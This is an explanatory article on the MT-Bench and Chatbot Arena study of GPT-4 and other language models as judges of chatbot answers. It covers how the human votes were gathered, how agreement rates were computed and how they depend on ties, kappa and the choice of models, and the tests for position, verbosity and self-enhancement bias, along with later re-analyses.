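# The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena study of language models as judges: agreement with people, biases and later tests

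## What the study asked and how it collected its votes

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are LLMs that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Comparing two chatbots is easy when a question has one right answer. Many requests, such as those for advice, explanations or a piece of writing, have no single right answer, so the standard method is to show people both chatbots' answers and ask which is better. An LLM judge is an LLM that does this task in place of people, grading or comparing other models' answers given to it in a prompt.

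In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how well a language model acting as a judge reproduces people's choices. Their main judge was GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. They reported that it agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

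Zheng and colleagues had a stake in the method, since they had built Vicuna, one of the chatbots the study compared, and had used GPT-4 to grade it in a March 2023 blog post. By June other groups had adopted the approach, according to *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from LMSYS, the organization through which the team publishes its software and rankings. The team saw no systematic study of whether such grades matched human opinion, so they set out to do one.

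### Why multiple-choice tests fell short

Most benchmarks of the time posed closed questions with short answers that a program could mark. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, is typical. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" argues that such tests barely distinguished a base model, which has only learned to continue text, from a chatbot tuned from it, although users liked the chatbot far more. Figures from the June 2023 leaderboard support this claim.

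| Model | MMLU | Arena Elo (human votes) | MT-Bench score (GPT-4's grades, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 826 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 48.1 | 930 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.1 | 1008 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B | 52.1 | 1061 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 1130 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 1227 | 8.99 |

LLaMA-13B is a base model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA models trained further on instructions or conversations. The top three rows are within about one point of each other on MMLU. Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses. On its usual scale, Vicuna-7B's 182-point lead over LLaMA-13B means it should win about three in four comparisons between them. The Elo column matters more here than the MT-Bench column, because GPT-4 produced the MT-Bench scores and they aren't enough to show what people like. GPT-4 still scores far above the LLaMA family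 on MMLU, so the complaint applies fairly narrowly to models that know similar things but differ in how well they answer.

The paper opens with an example in which LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both correctly answered an MMLU question by saying that the money supply increases when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated three times, in slightly different words, that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B wrote three paragraphs, on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 picked it as the better answer. Few people would disagree with the choice, but choosing the better of two answers is easier than checking either of them. GPT-4 called Vicuna's answer accurate, although its paragraph on interest rates gets the effect backwards by warning that bond purchases may make mortgages and car loans more expensive.

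If closed questions miss this difference, the alternative is to ask open ones, but then someone has to grade the replies. Fixed rules cannot do this, and the authors argued that older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, cannot either. They regarded human judgment as the gold standard but found it slow and expensive to collect. They expected an LLM to do better than a formula because developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. A model trained this way might have absorbed a good deal of human taste. To test whether it had absorbed enough, they needed two sets of questions with human votes on the answers.

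### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench is the smaller and more controlled of the two. The authors wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, knowledge of science and engineering, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. LMSYS explained that the categories came from prompts users had typed into Chatbot Arena. Every question has two turns, so a model must answer 160 prompts. The authors made many of the questions hard to spread out the models' scores.

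One writing item first asks for an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. Readers may reasonably prefer different posts. In the second turn, the user tells the model to rewrite its previous response so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Anyone can check by eye whether the new version follows this rule, and the model has to work from its own earlier text to produce it. The second turn therefore makes it easy to see when a model writes pleasant prose but loses track of the conversation or the rule.

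Taste plays almost no part in grading the math items. In one of them, the model must compute f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then, in the second turn, find an x for which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, a correct first answer also gives the only real solution to the second question. A judge that cannot do the algebra is likely to grade the answers wrongly. A single agreement rate over all of MT-Bench therefore mixes questions of preference with questions of fact.

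Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. It was free and required no registration, and voters were unpaid. Because users brought their own questions, the votes cover whatever people wanted from a chatbot that spring. The site collected about 30,000 votes in about a month.

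### The human votes

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues generated answers from six models: LLaMA-13B, two chatbots built on it (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B), and the commercial models Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and described them as expert-level. Each labeler judged at least 20 random questions, voting once on the first turn and again on the second, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers paid $20 for 20 questions, which they estimated at about $35 an hour. That rate implies that labelers spent less than two minutes per question reading two conversations and casting two votes.

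Six models make 15 pairs, and 15 pairs on 80 questions with two turns each make 2,400 possible comparisons. Three thousand votes spread at random over these comparisons average little more than one each. The LLM judges graded every pair of answers, but only some pairs were judged by a second person, so any figure for how often people agree with each other has to come from those pairs.

The labelers worked under conditions that anyone repeating the exercise should know about:

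- They read an instruction almost identical to the judge's prompt, with a request to "use the tie button sparsely" added at the end.
- They could skip up to five questions if they did not feel confident.
- For some questions, such as those in math and reasoning, they could look at a reference solution.
- When a labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's, the interface displayed GPT-4's written judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The labeler could call it wrong, call it reasonable and keep the vote, or call it reasonable and ask to change the vote.

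The last step is awkward because labelers had to reconsider only when they disagreed with GPT-4, and someone who has read several of its explanations may start to weigh answers as it does. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether their agreement figures use the votes from before or after this step. A cleaner design would collect every vote before showing labelers GPT-4's judgments.

The second set of votes is a random sample of 3,000 from the 30,000 on Chatbot Arena, limited to single-turn conversations. It covers a somewhat wider range of models, including Koala-13B and Dolly-12B, and the votes came from 2,114 different internet addresses. These voters had no expert credentials or common rubric, but they had an advantage over the graduate students because they had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted from them. Only the user who held each conversation voted on it, so the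 Arena data can show how often GPT-4 agrees with users but not how often users would agree with each other. The study relies entirely on MT-Bench to measure agreement between people.

LMSYS (2023) released the study's data in July of that year, so readers can recompute the paper's numbers. The release, which Arena now hosts, includes about 3,300 expert votes, a notebook that computes the agreement between GPT-4 and the labelers, and 33,000 conversations from more than 13,000 Chatbot Arena users. Each conversation comes with the names of the two models, the full text and the vote.

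Chatbot Arena became a company in 2025 and renamed itself Arena in January 2026. By that June, it counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 harder prompts, succeeded MT-Bench in 2024. Arena presented it as much better at telling strong models apart. MT-Bench's code is still public in FastChat, a software repository that LMSYS maintains.

### Three ways of judging

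Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use an LLM as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The human voters had the same task. This method suits small differences because the judge sees both answers at once. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The 28 models on the June 2023 leaderboard make 378 pairs, and judging each pair on 160 turns in both orders would take about 121,000 calls to the judge.

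Single-answer grading needs 4,480 calls for the same leaderboard. The judge scores one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and a model's MT-Bench score is the average over its 160 turns. To compare these scores with human votes, one converts them into pairwise verdicts in which the higher-scoring answer wins. The authors expected this method to miss subtle differences between two answers. They also warned that absolute scores may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, which is a reason not to compare MT-Bench scores from different versions of GPT-4.

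Reference-guided grading adds a solution to the prompt and works with either of the other two methods. It is meant for math and reasoning questions, where GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem that it could solve when asked separately. In the study's test, the judge wrote the reference answer itself, in a separate call, before it saw the answers under comparison. The method helps when mistakes in those answers would mislead the judge, but not when the judge cannot solve the problem.

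The default pairwise prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation, then give its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The prompt also tells the judge not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. Rewarding detail conflicts somewhat with ignoring length, and the prompt gives no guidance on how to balance the two. For math and reasoning, the study used a narrower prompt that mentions only correctness and helpfulness.

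When the authors split the two turns of a question into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes mixed up which assistant had said what. In one case, the user asked for five ideas for turning artworks into experiences for children, then for a concrete plan for the second idea. Assistant A correctly planned its own second idea, which was based on a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down because the second idea on Assistant B's list was the *Mona Lisa*. The authors then put both complete conversations into one prompt and told the judge to focus on the second question, which made such errors much rarer.

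The main results also depend on a rule for handling answer order. LLM judges tend to favor an answer because of where it appears, so the researchers ran every pairwise comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Any inconsistent result became a tie. For example, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to a question about business etiquette in Japan. It called whichever answer came first more detailed, so the result was a tie. The researchers called this approach conservative. They also mentioned assigning the order at random, which takes fewer judgments and lets the errors average out over many comparisons.

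Under this rule, a judge's tie can mean something different from a human's. A human tie means that one person, who judged the pair once and in one order, thought neither answer was better. A judge's tie can mean the same thing, or it can mean that the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The human voters' instructions also discouraged ties.

### What the authors left out

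"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" focuses on helpfulness and, in its own words, "largely neglects safety". It describes honesty and harmlessness as equally important in a chat assistant. The authors expected that an LLM judge could assess those qualities too with a modified prompt, but they did not test this. The votes therefore provide no direct evidence that a model can flag dangerous or deceptive answers, whatever the agreement rate.

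Each vote in the study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict on helpfulness. A vote for answer A therefore does not show whether the voter found it more correct or only better written, and a model judge and a person can agree on A for unrelated reasons. The paper suggested that later work separate these dimensions. It also recommended using preference benchmarks alongside tests such as MMLU, not instead of them, because no single benchmark in its comparison determined which model was best.

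## How agreement was calculated and what "over 80%" means

Zheng and colleagues define the agreement rate between two types of judge as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. To measure GPT-4's agreement with people, they compare its verdict with a randomly chosen labeler's vote. To measure agreement among people, they compare the votes of two different labelers who judged the same pair of answers.

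Each agreement rate has two versions in the paper. The rate with ties (setup S1) covers all votes, and the possible verdicts are A, B and tie. The rate without ties (setup S2) covers only cases where both judges picked a winner. The study's "over 80%" is a rate without ties.

| Verdicts compared | With ties | Number of votes | Without ties | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
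| People with each other, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 1,325 | 85% | 864 |
| People with each other, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 707 | 82% | 474 |
| GPT-4 and people, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 |

The 85% for the first turn counts only the 859 of 1,343 votes in which neither GPT-4 nor the labeler called a tie. Over all 1,343, they picked the same winner about 54% of the time and opposite winners about 10% of the time, and at least one of them called a tie in the other 36%. Two people also picked the same winner about 54% of the time, but they picked opposite winners about 13% of the time. GPT-4's agreement rate with people is therefore higher than the rate between two people because it picked the opposite winner slightly less often.

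GPT-4's four-point lead, 85% to 81%, is also small for the amount of data. Even if every vote were independent, the margin of error would be about four points. The votes aren't independent, since each labeler cast many of them, so the true margin is probably wider. On the second turn, with ties included, people agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them. The table therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but not that it agrees more often.

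### What leaving out ties does

Ties can reasonably be left out, since some of GPT-4's ties are only cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. But a judge that calls a tie whenever the choice is hard will then show high agreement, because only the easier cases remain.

In the Arena data, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties and Claude-v1 84%, only a few points behind GPT-4. With ties, they fell to 54% and 53%, against 64% for GPT-4. Both picked a consistent winner less often than GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues also trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Arena votes to predict the verdict, and it reached 85.5% without ties but only 56.8% with them. A rate without ties barely separates a strong judge from a weak one that often fails to pick a consistent winner, so anyone who reports it should also report how many cases it covers.

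Single-answer grading has a milder form of the same problem. When GPT-4 scored each answer separately, it often gave two answers the same score, which counts as a tie. Its agreement with people on the first turn was still 85% when ties were excluded, but 60% when they were included.

Whether a judge's tie is a mistake depends on what people thought of the same pair of answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes pairs where people agree on the better answer from pairs where they don't commit to one. A tie loses information when people agree, but is the right verdict when they don't commit. Users can't tell from a single agreement rate which kind of tie a judge is producing.

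### Correcting for chance

Two judges who choose at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Zheng and colleagues give chance levels of 50% without ties and 33% with ties, though they do not report kappa. For the first turn of MT-Bench, their numbers give:

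| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70 | (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.49 |
| People with each other | (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.62 | (0.63 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.45 |

On the usual verbal scale, which *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) applies to its own LLM judges, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" agreement and 0.6 or more is "substantial". The same votes therefore count as either moderate or substantial agreement, depending on how one treats ties.

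These values are approximations because the chance levels of 50% and 33% assume that all verdicts are equally common. Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from how often each judge uses each verdict, which anyone with the individual votes could do.

### Is agreement between people the right yardstick?

The authors warn that agreement among people may understate how well a judge could do. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so their agreement rate is one in three, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

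The same thing happens with larger groups. If 90% of people prefer answer A, two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks A will agree with 90% of them. So GPT-4 can exceed the rate of agreement between people by regularly picking the more popular answer. That ability is useful and supports using GPT-4 in place of one randomly chosen labeler, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 predicts people's preferences as well as anyone could.

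If two people agree 81% of the time, the highest score a judge could reach, by always picking the more popular answer, is between 81% and 89%. It would be 89% if every question split people in the same proportion, and 81% if people were unanimous on some questions and evenly divided on the rest. GPT-4's 85% is in the middle of that range, although it was measured on a somewhat different set of comparisons from the 81%.

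Zheng and colleagues also compared verdicts with the majority of the human votes on each question. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the majority 85% of the time on the first turn, and an individual human did so 90% of the time. The individual has an advantage in this comparison because their own vote helps form the majority.

With two voters, this advantage can be calculated from how often they agree, so the reported 90% gives almost no information beyond the 81%. If both vote the same way, each agrees with the majority. If they differ, there is no majority, and the paper counts half an agreement. Two people who agree 81% of the time therefore score 81% plus half of 19%, or 90.5%, close to the reported 90%. With ties included, the same calculation turns 63% into 81.5%, and the paper reports 81%.

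A fairer test would compare each person with the majority of the other voters, but this needs several votes on each comparison. The study has 1,343 first-turn votes on 821 comparisons, so in many comparisons the "majority" is one person.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to be careful with averages. If two people disagree about an item, a third verdict can't make the disagreement worse, so even a random judge looks about as good as they do. Differences between a judge and people appear on the items where people agree. In one dataset, where annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, they all gave the same label for 58% of items, and Claude 3 Sonnet matched them on 89% of those. The paper reports the same pattern for MT-Bench comparisons with at least three votes. LLM judges seem to match people where the votes are divided and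 fall behind where they are consistent. The paper recommends reporting agreement separately for the two groups, which is possible with three or more votes per item.

### The average depends on which models are compared

GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when one was much better. This is unsurprising, since most people and judges can tell a good answer from a very bad one.

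The 85% agreement partly reflects the choice of six models, which ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. With the same judge, adding more weak models would have raised the average, and removing them would have lowered it.

Most people who use an LLM judge want to compare two versions of a system, or a new model with a close rival. For these comparisons, agreement is closer to 70%, which gives a kappa of only 0.40 if chance agreement is 50%. That figure also excludes ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes and found that ties became more frequent as the models became more evenly matched (correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and winning margin). For pairs with margins near the bottom of the range, counting a tie as half a vote for each side raised the number of human votes needed to detect the better model from 186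 to 300.

### What people did when they saw GPT-4's verdict

When labelers disagreed with GPT-4's verdict and then saw its explanation, they called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better.

Another possible reading is that GPT-4 writes persuasive explanations, even for wrong verdicts. The study did not independently check who was right, and it did not show people a comparable explanation from another person who disagreed with them. The 75% still suggests that many disagreements were close calls.

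The paper does not specify whether the agreement figures include these changed votes, which could matter a lot. If GPT-4 and people agreed 66% of the time at first, and 34% of the people who disagreed then adopted its verdict, agreement would rise to about 78%. Arena provides a partial check, because its voters never saw GPT-4's opinion. Agreement there was 64% with ties and 87% without, close to the MT-Bench figures of 66% and 85%. The questions and voters were different, but the similarity makes it less likely that changed votes account for much of the MT-Bench result.

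### Recalculations on the MT-Bench votes

Because the votes are public, other researchers have recalculated agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, used the 761 comparisons that had two or more human votes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. It can handle any number of voters per item, which Cohen's kappa can't, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Haldar and Hockenmaier ranked a tie between a vote for A and a vote for B, so a vote for A conflicts less with a tie than with a vote for B.

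They found an alpha of 0.478 among people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people, the reverse of the order in the original first-turn results. Their analysis differs from the original in several ways, including the subset of comparisons, the pooling of both turns and the partial credit for ties, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal. Both values are far below 0.8, which they cite as the accepted threshold for good agreement. The low agreement among people is the more important result for anyone using these votes as a gold standard.

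Haldar and Hockenmaier also give raw accuracies of 82.7% for people and 67.1% for GPT-4. The alphas are the better comparison, because the accuracies measure agreement with the human majority, which again favors the people since their own votes help form it.

They then ran three open models three times each on the same comparisons. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A judge whose verdicts often change between runs cannot agree consistently with anyone else, so the agreement rate from a single run may be misleading. These models ran with random sampling on, which makes their verdicts vary more.

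*BayesJudge* (2026) provides a smaller check, using 303 comparisons with exactly two human votes each. In the held-out fifth, about 60 comparisons, the two votes matched 65.6% of the time. The figure is rough because the sample is small, but it falls between the original study's 63% and 67%.

### Newer judges and a disputed explanation

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. Agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than the agreement rate.

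They attribute this gap to chance. They say A, B and tie are about equally common in the MT-Bench votes, so chance agreement is about one third and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But those figures give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667, or roughly 0.77. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which is impossible if the three verdicts are equally common.

Ties are a better explanation. Norman and colleagues' agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties, but their kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third corresponds to an agreement rate of about 65%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023 with ties included. If so, most of the drop comes from including ties, and the rest comes from kappa's correction for chance.

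*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured agreement on 400 MT-Bench votes, counting a tie as a verdict that the judge must match. The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders. It agreed with people 71.0% of the time, and its kappa on the same votes was 0.549, 16 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same setup, whereas Norman and colleagues reported 84.3% for that model with human ties excluded.

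Their advice to report kappa next to the agreement rate is still good. It only works if both come from the same votes.

Agreement rates for the same model can differ even when they are all described as excluding ties. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) reports that GPT-4o agrees with 90.6% of MT-Bench votes without ties and 77.3% with them. Norman and colleagues reported 83.2% for the same model without human ties. One possible reason is that the judge's own ties can be counted as misses or dropped. Another is that the studies may have used different samples of votes.

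None of these results is clearly better than GPT-4's in 2023, although many of the judges are much stronger models. The most likely reason is that two people agree with each other only about two thirds of the time, which leaves little room for a better judge to score higher.

### Later tests on Arena votes

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled 2,000 Arena votes, of which 1,997 were usable. Their best judge, mimo-v2-pro, agreed with the voters 74.2% of the time. Within the Qwen3 family, agreement rose from 62.5% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 68.8% for the largest (32 billion).

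The 74.2% is hard to compare with the original 64% and 87% because Yang and colleagues do not state how they treated human ties in the Arena sample, though their own checklist for such studies includes this. Their best judge did clearly better than GPT-4 did in 2023 if they kept the ties, but clearly worse if they left them out.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) gives the full counts for GPT-4.1 on another set of Arena votes. The judge picked the same winner as the voter 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times, or 68% agreement excluding ties. This is far below the original 87% for GPT-4, even though GPT-4.1 is the newer model.

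The difference may come partly from the models being compared and partly from the procedure. GPT-4.1 judged each pair once, in random order, and called a tie in only 4.25% of cases. The 2023 study counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, which removed many of the hardest cases from the agreement rate that excludes ties. A team that copies the prompt but judges each pair only once will probably not reproduce the 87%.

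## Testing the judge for bias and for errors in math

A judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. This matters most when two models are close, because a small bias can change which one ranks higher. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested their judges for three biases and for errors in grading math. Most of these tests were small, and later studies have examined the same problems with more data or better controls.

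### Position bias

To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice, using random sampling so that the answers would differ. Each judge then compared the two answers in both orders. The researchers called a judge consistent on a question if its verdict was the same in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favored whichever answer came first | Favored whichever answer came second | Consistent with example judgments in the prompt |
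|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 55.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 63.7% |

In the few remaining cases, the judge didn't give its verdict in the required format.

This is a hard test because the same model wrote both answers, and even people sometimes can't tell such answers apart. If neither answer is better, a slight bias toward the first one can decide the verdict. GPT-4 was consistent more often when it compared GPT-3.5 with other models: 67.5% of the time for Claude-v1, 73.8% for Vicuna-13B and 98.8% for the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The 65% is therefore closer to a worst case than to an average. It is still the relevant figure for comparing two versions of one system, since their answers are often nearly the same.

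Consistency also varied with the subject, from 86% in math and coding to 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. A judge can make the same error in both orders, so its verdicts in math can be consistent but wrong.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers seems to do little. When the researchers removed that instruction and the request for an explanation from the default prompt, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80. Asking for two scores instead of a verdict lowered it more, to 51.2%. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

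The last column of the table shows the effect of adding three example judgments to the prompt: one win for A, one win for B and one tie. All three judges became more consistent, but GPT-3.5's bias partly shifted toward the second answer, which it favored in 28.7% of cases, up from 1.2%. The longer prompt also made each call four times as expensive, and GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same. The researchers kept the plain prompt and relied on judging every pair in both orders.

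Newer judges appear less sensitive to the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues swapped the order for 17 of their judges on MT-Bench comparisons, and the share of verdicts that changed averaged 9.9%, ranging from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. A rough comparison is GPT-4's average of about 20% over the three pairs of different models above. Comparing the new rates with GPT-4's 35% in 2023 would be misleading, because MT-Bench comparisons include many lopsided pairs. The rates also depend on the questions. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items with objectively correct verdicts, the average rose to 17.3%, and GPT-4o-mini changed 38.0% of its verdicts.

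The share of changed verdicts doesn't show whether a judge favors one position or is just erratic. Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 changed almost the same share of their verdicts (18.9% and 18.1%). But Qwen's choices were 19 points from an even split between the two positions, while Minimax's were only 2 points from one, so Minimax's changes went in both directions and look more like noise. Qwen was also the most consistent of the 17 judges when it saw the same comparison again, so running it several times in a single order would have made it look very reliable.

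### Verbosity bias

For the verbosity test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items in front of the original ones, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. The judge failed if it preferred the lengthened answer to the original.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed in two (8.7%). In one example, about how cells turn DNA into proteins, GPT-3.5 called the padded answer more comprehensive. Claude-v1 praised it for mentioning who coined the term "central dogma", although the original answer contained the same sentence. GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the shorter answer. All the judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the extra text caused the failures.

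The test used only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The padding was also cruder than the caveats, background or extra examples that chatbots more often add, whose usefulness is harder to judge. The default prompt already told judges to ignore length, and the study tested no other remedy.

Norman and colleagues instead tested for verbosity bias by calculating, for each of 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The highest value was 0.010, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical problem, but warned that they had used only one prompt and one measure.

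This doesn't show that the newer judges would pass the padding test. Padding lengthens an answer without changing its content, so preferring the padded version is clearly a mistake. In ordinary answers, quality varies along with length. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, a good judge should pick them more often, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge undervalues them. If they tend to be worse, the judge could still have a preference for length despite a correlation of zero. To find out, one would need to compare the judge's correlation with length to that of people's votes on the same answers.

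The values are also oddly small. In 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, so the measure may not be detecting much. A user worried about length can easily repeat the padding test on their own answers.

### Self-enhancement bias

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-enhancement bias by comparing each model's win rate under different judges with its win rate in the human votes, leaving out ties. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than in the human votes, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself.

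The study could not determine whether these numbers showed a bias in the models toward their own answers. The data were limited, the differences were small, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some other models more than people did. For example, a judge that gives more weight to thoroughness than the voters do will overrate every thorough model, possibly including itself. A proper experiment would keep the quality of an answer fixed and change only which model wrote it. According to the study, this is hard to do because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

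The difficulty is easy to state in symbols. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as

P(own answer wins) = σ(δ + b)

where δ is how much better the judge's answer really is, b is its bias toward itself, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A high win rate can come from a large δ or a large b. Chen and colleagues estimate the unbiased value, σ(δ), from the combined verdicts of three other models, and subtract it. These combined verdicts matched human annotators on 74 of 100 test items, so they are a usable but imperfect stand-in for quality.

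The correction can reverse a conclusion. The three-model panel gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a 54.5% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen gave them 52.3%, so it slightly underrated its own answers, even though comparing its figure with Llama's 50.0% suggests that at least one of the two models favored itself. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the measured bias was 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and only 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one, so Chen and colleagues recommend larger models as judges.

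However, a very small model may be unable to tell which answer is better. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer about half the time, and when that answer is nearly always worse, guessing looks like a strong bias toward itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, kept the opposing answer the same, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

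Their results for the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots, show how much this matters:

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
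| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Small models appear the most biased in the middle column, as Chen and colleagues found, but the least biased in the last column. The smallest models were close to guessing, regardless of who had written the answer. The larger ones chose inferior answers less often, but were more likely to choose them when the answers were their own.

Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23 points on MMLU, based on 58 questions, but on news summaries GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own weaker summary than for another model's.

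One objection is that a judge may find its own mistake more convincing than a different one because it is prone to making it. The researchers repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and the results were similar but less precise. For AlpacaEval, "inferior" also means that a panel of models preferred the other answer, so some of the excess could come from a judge whose taste differs from the panel's. That would still inflate the judge's own score, though it would not be favoritism in the usual sense.

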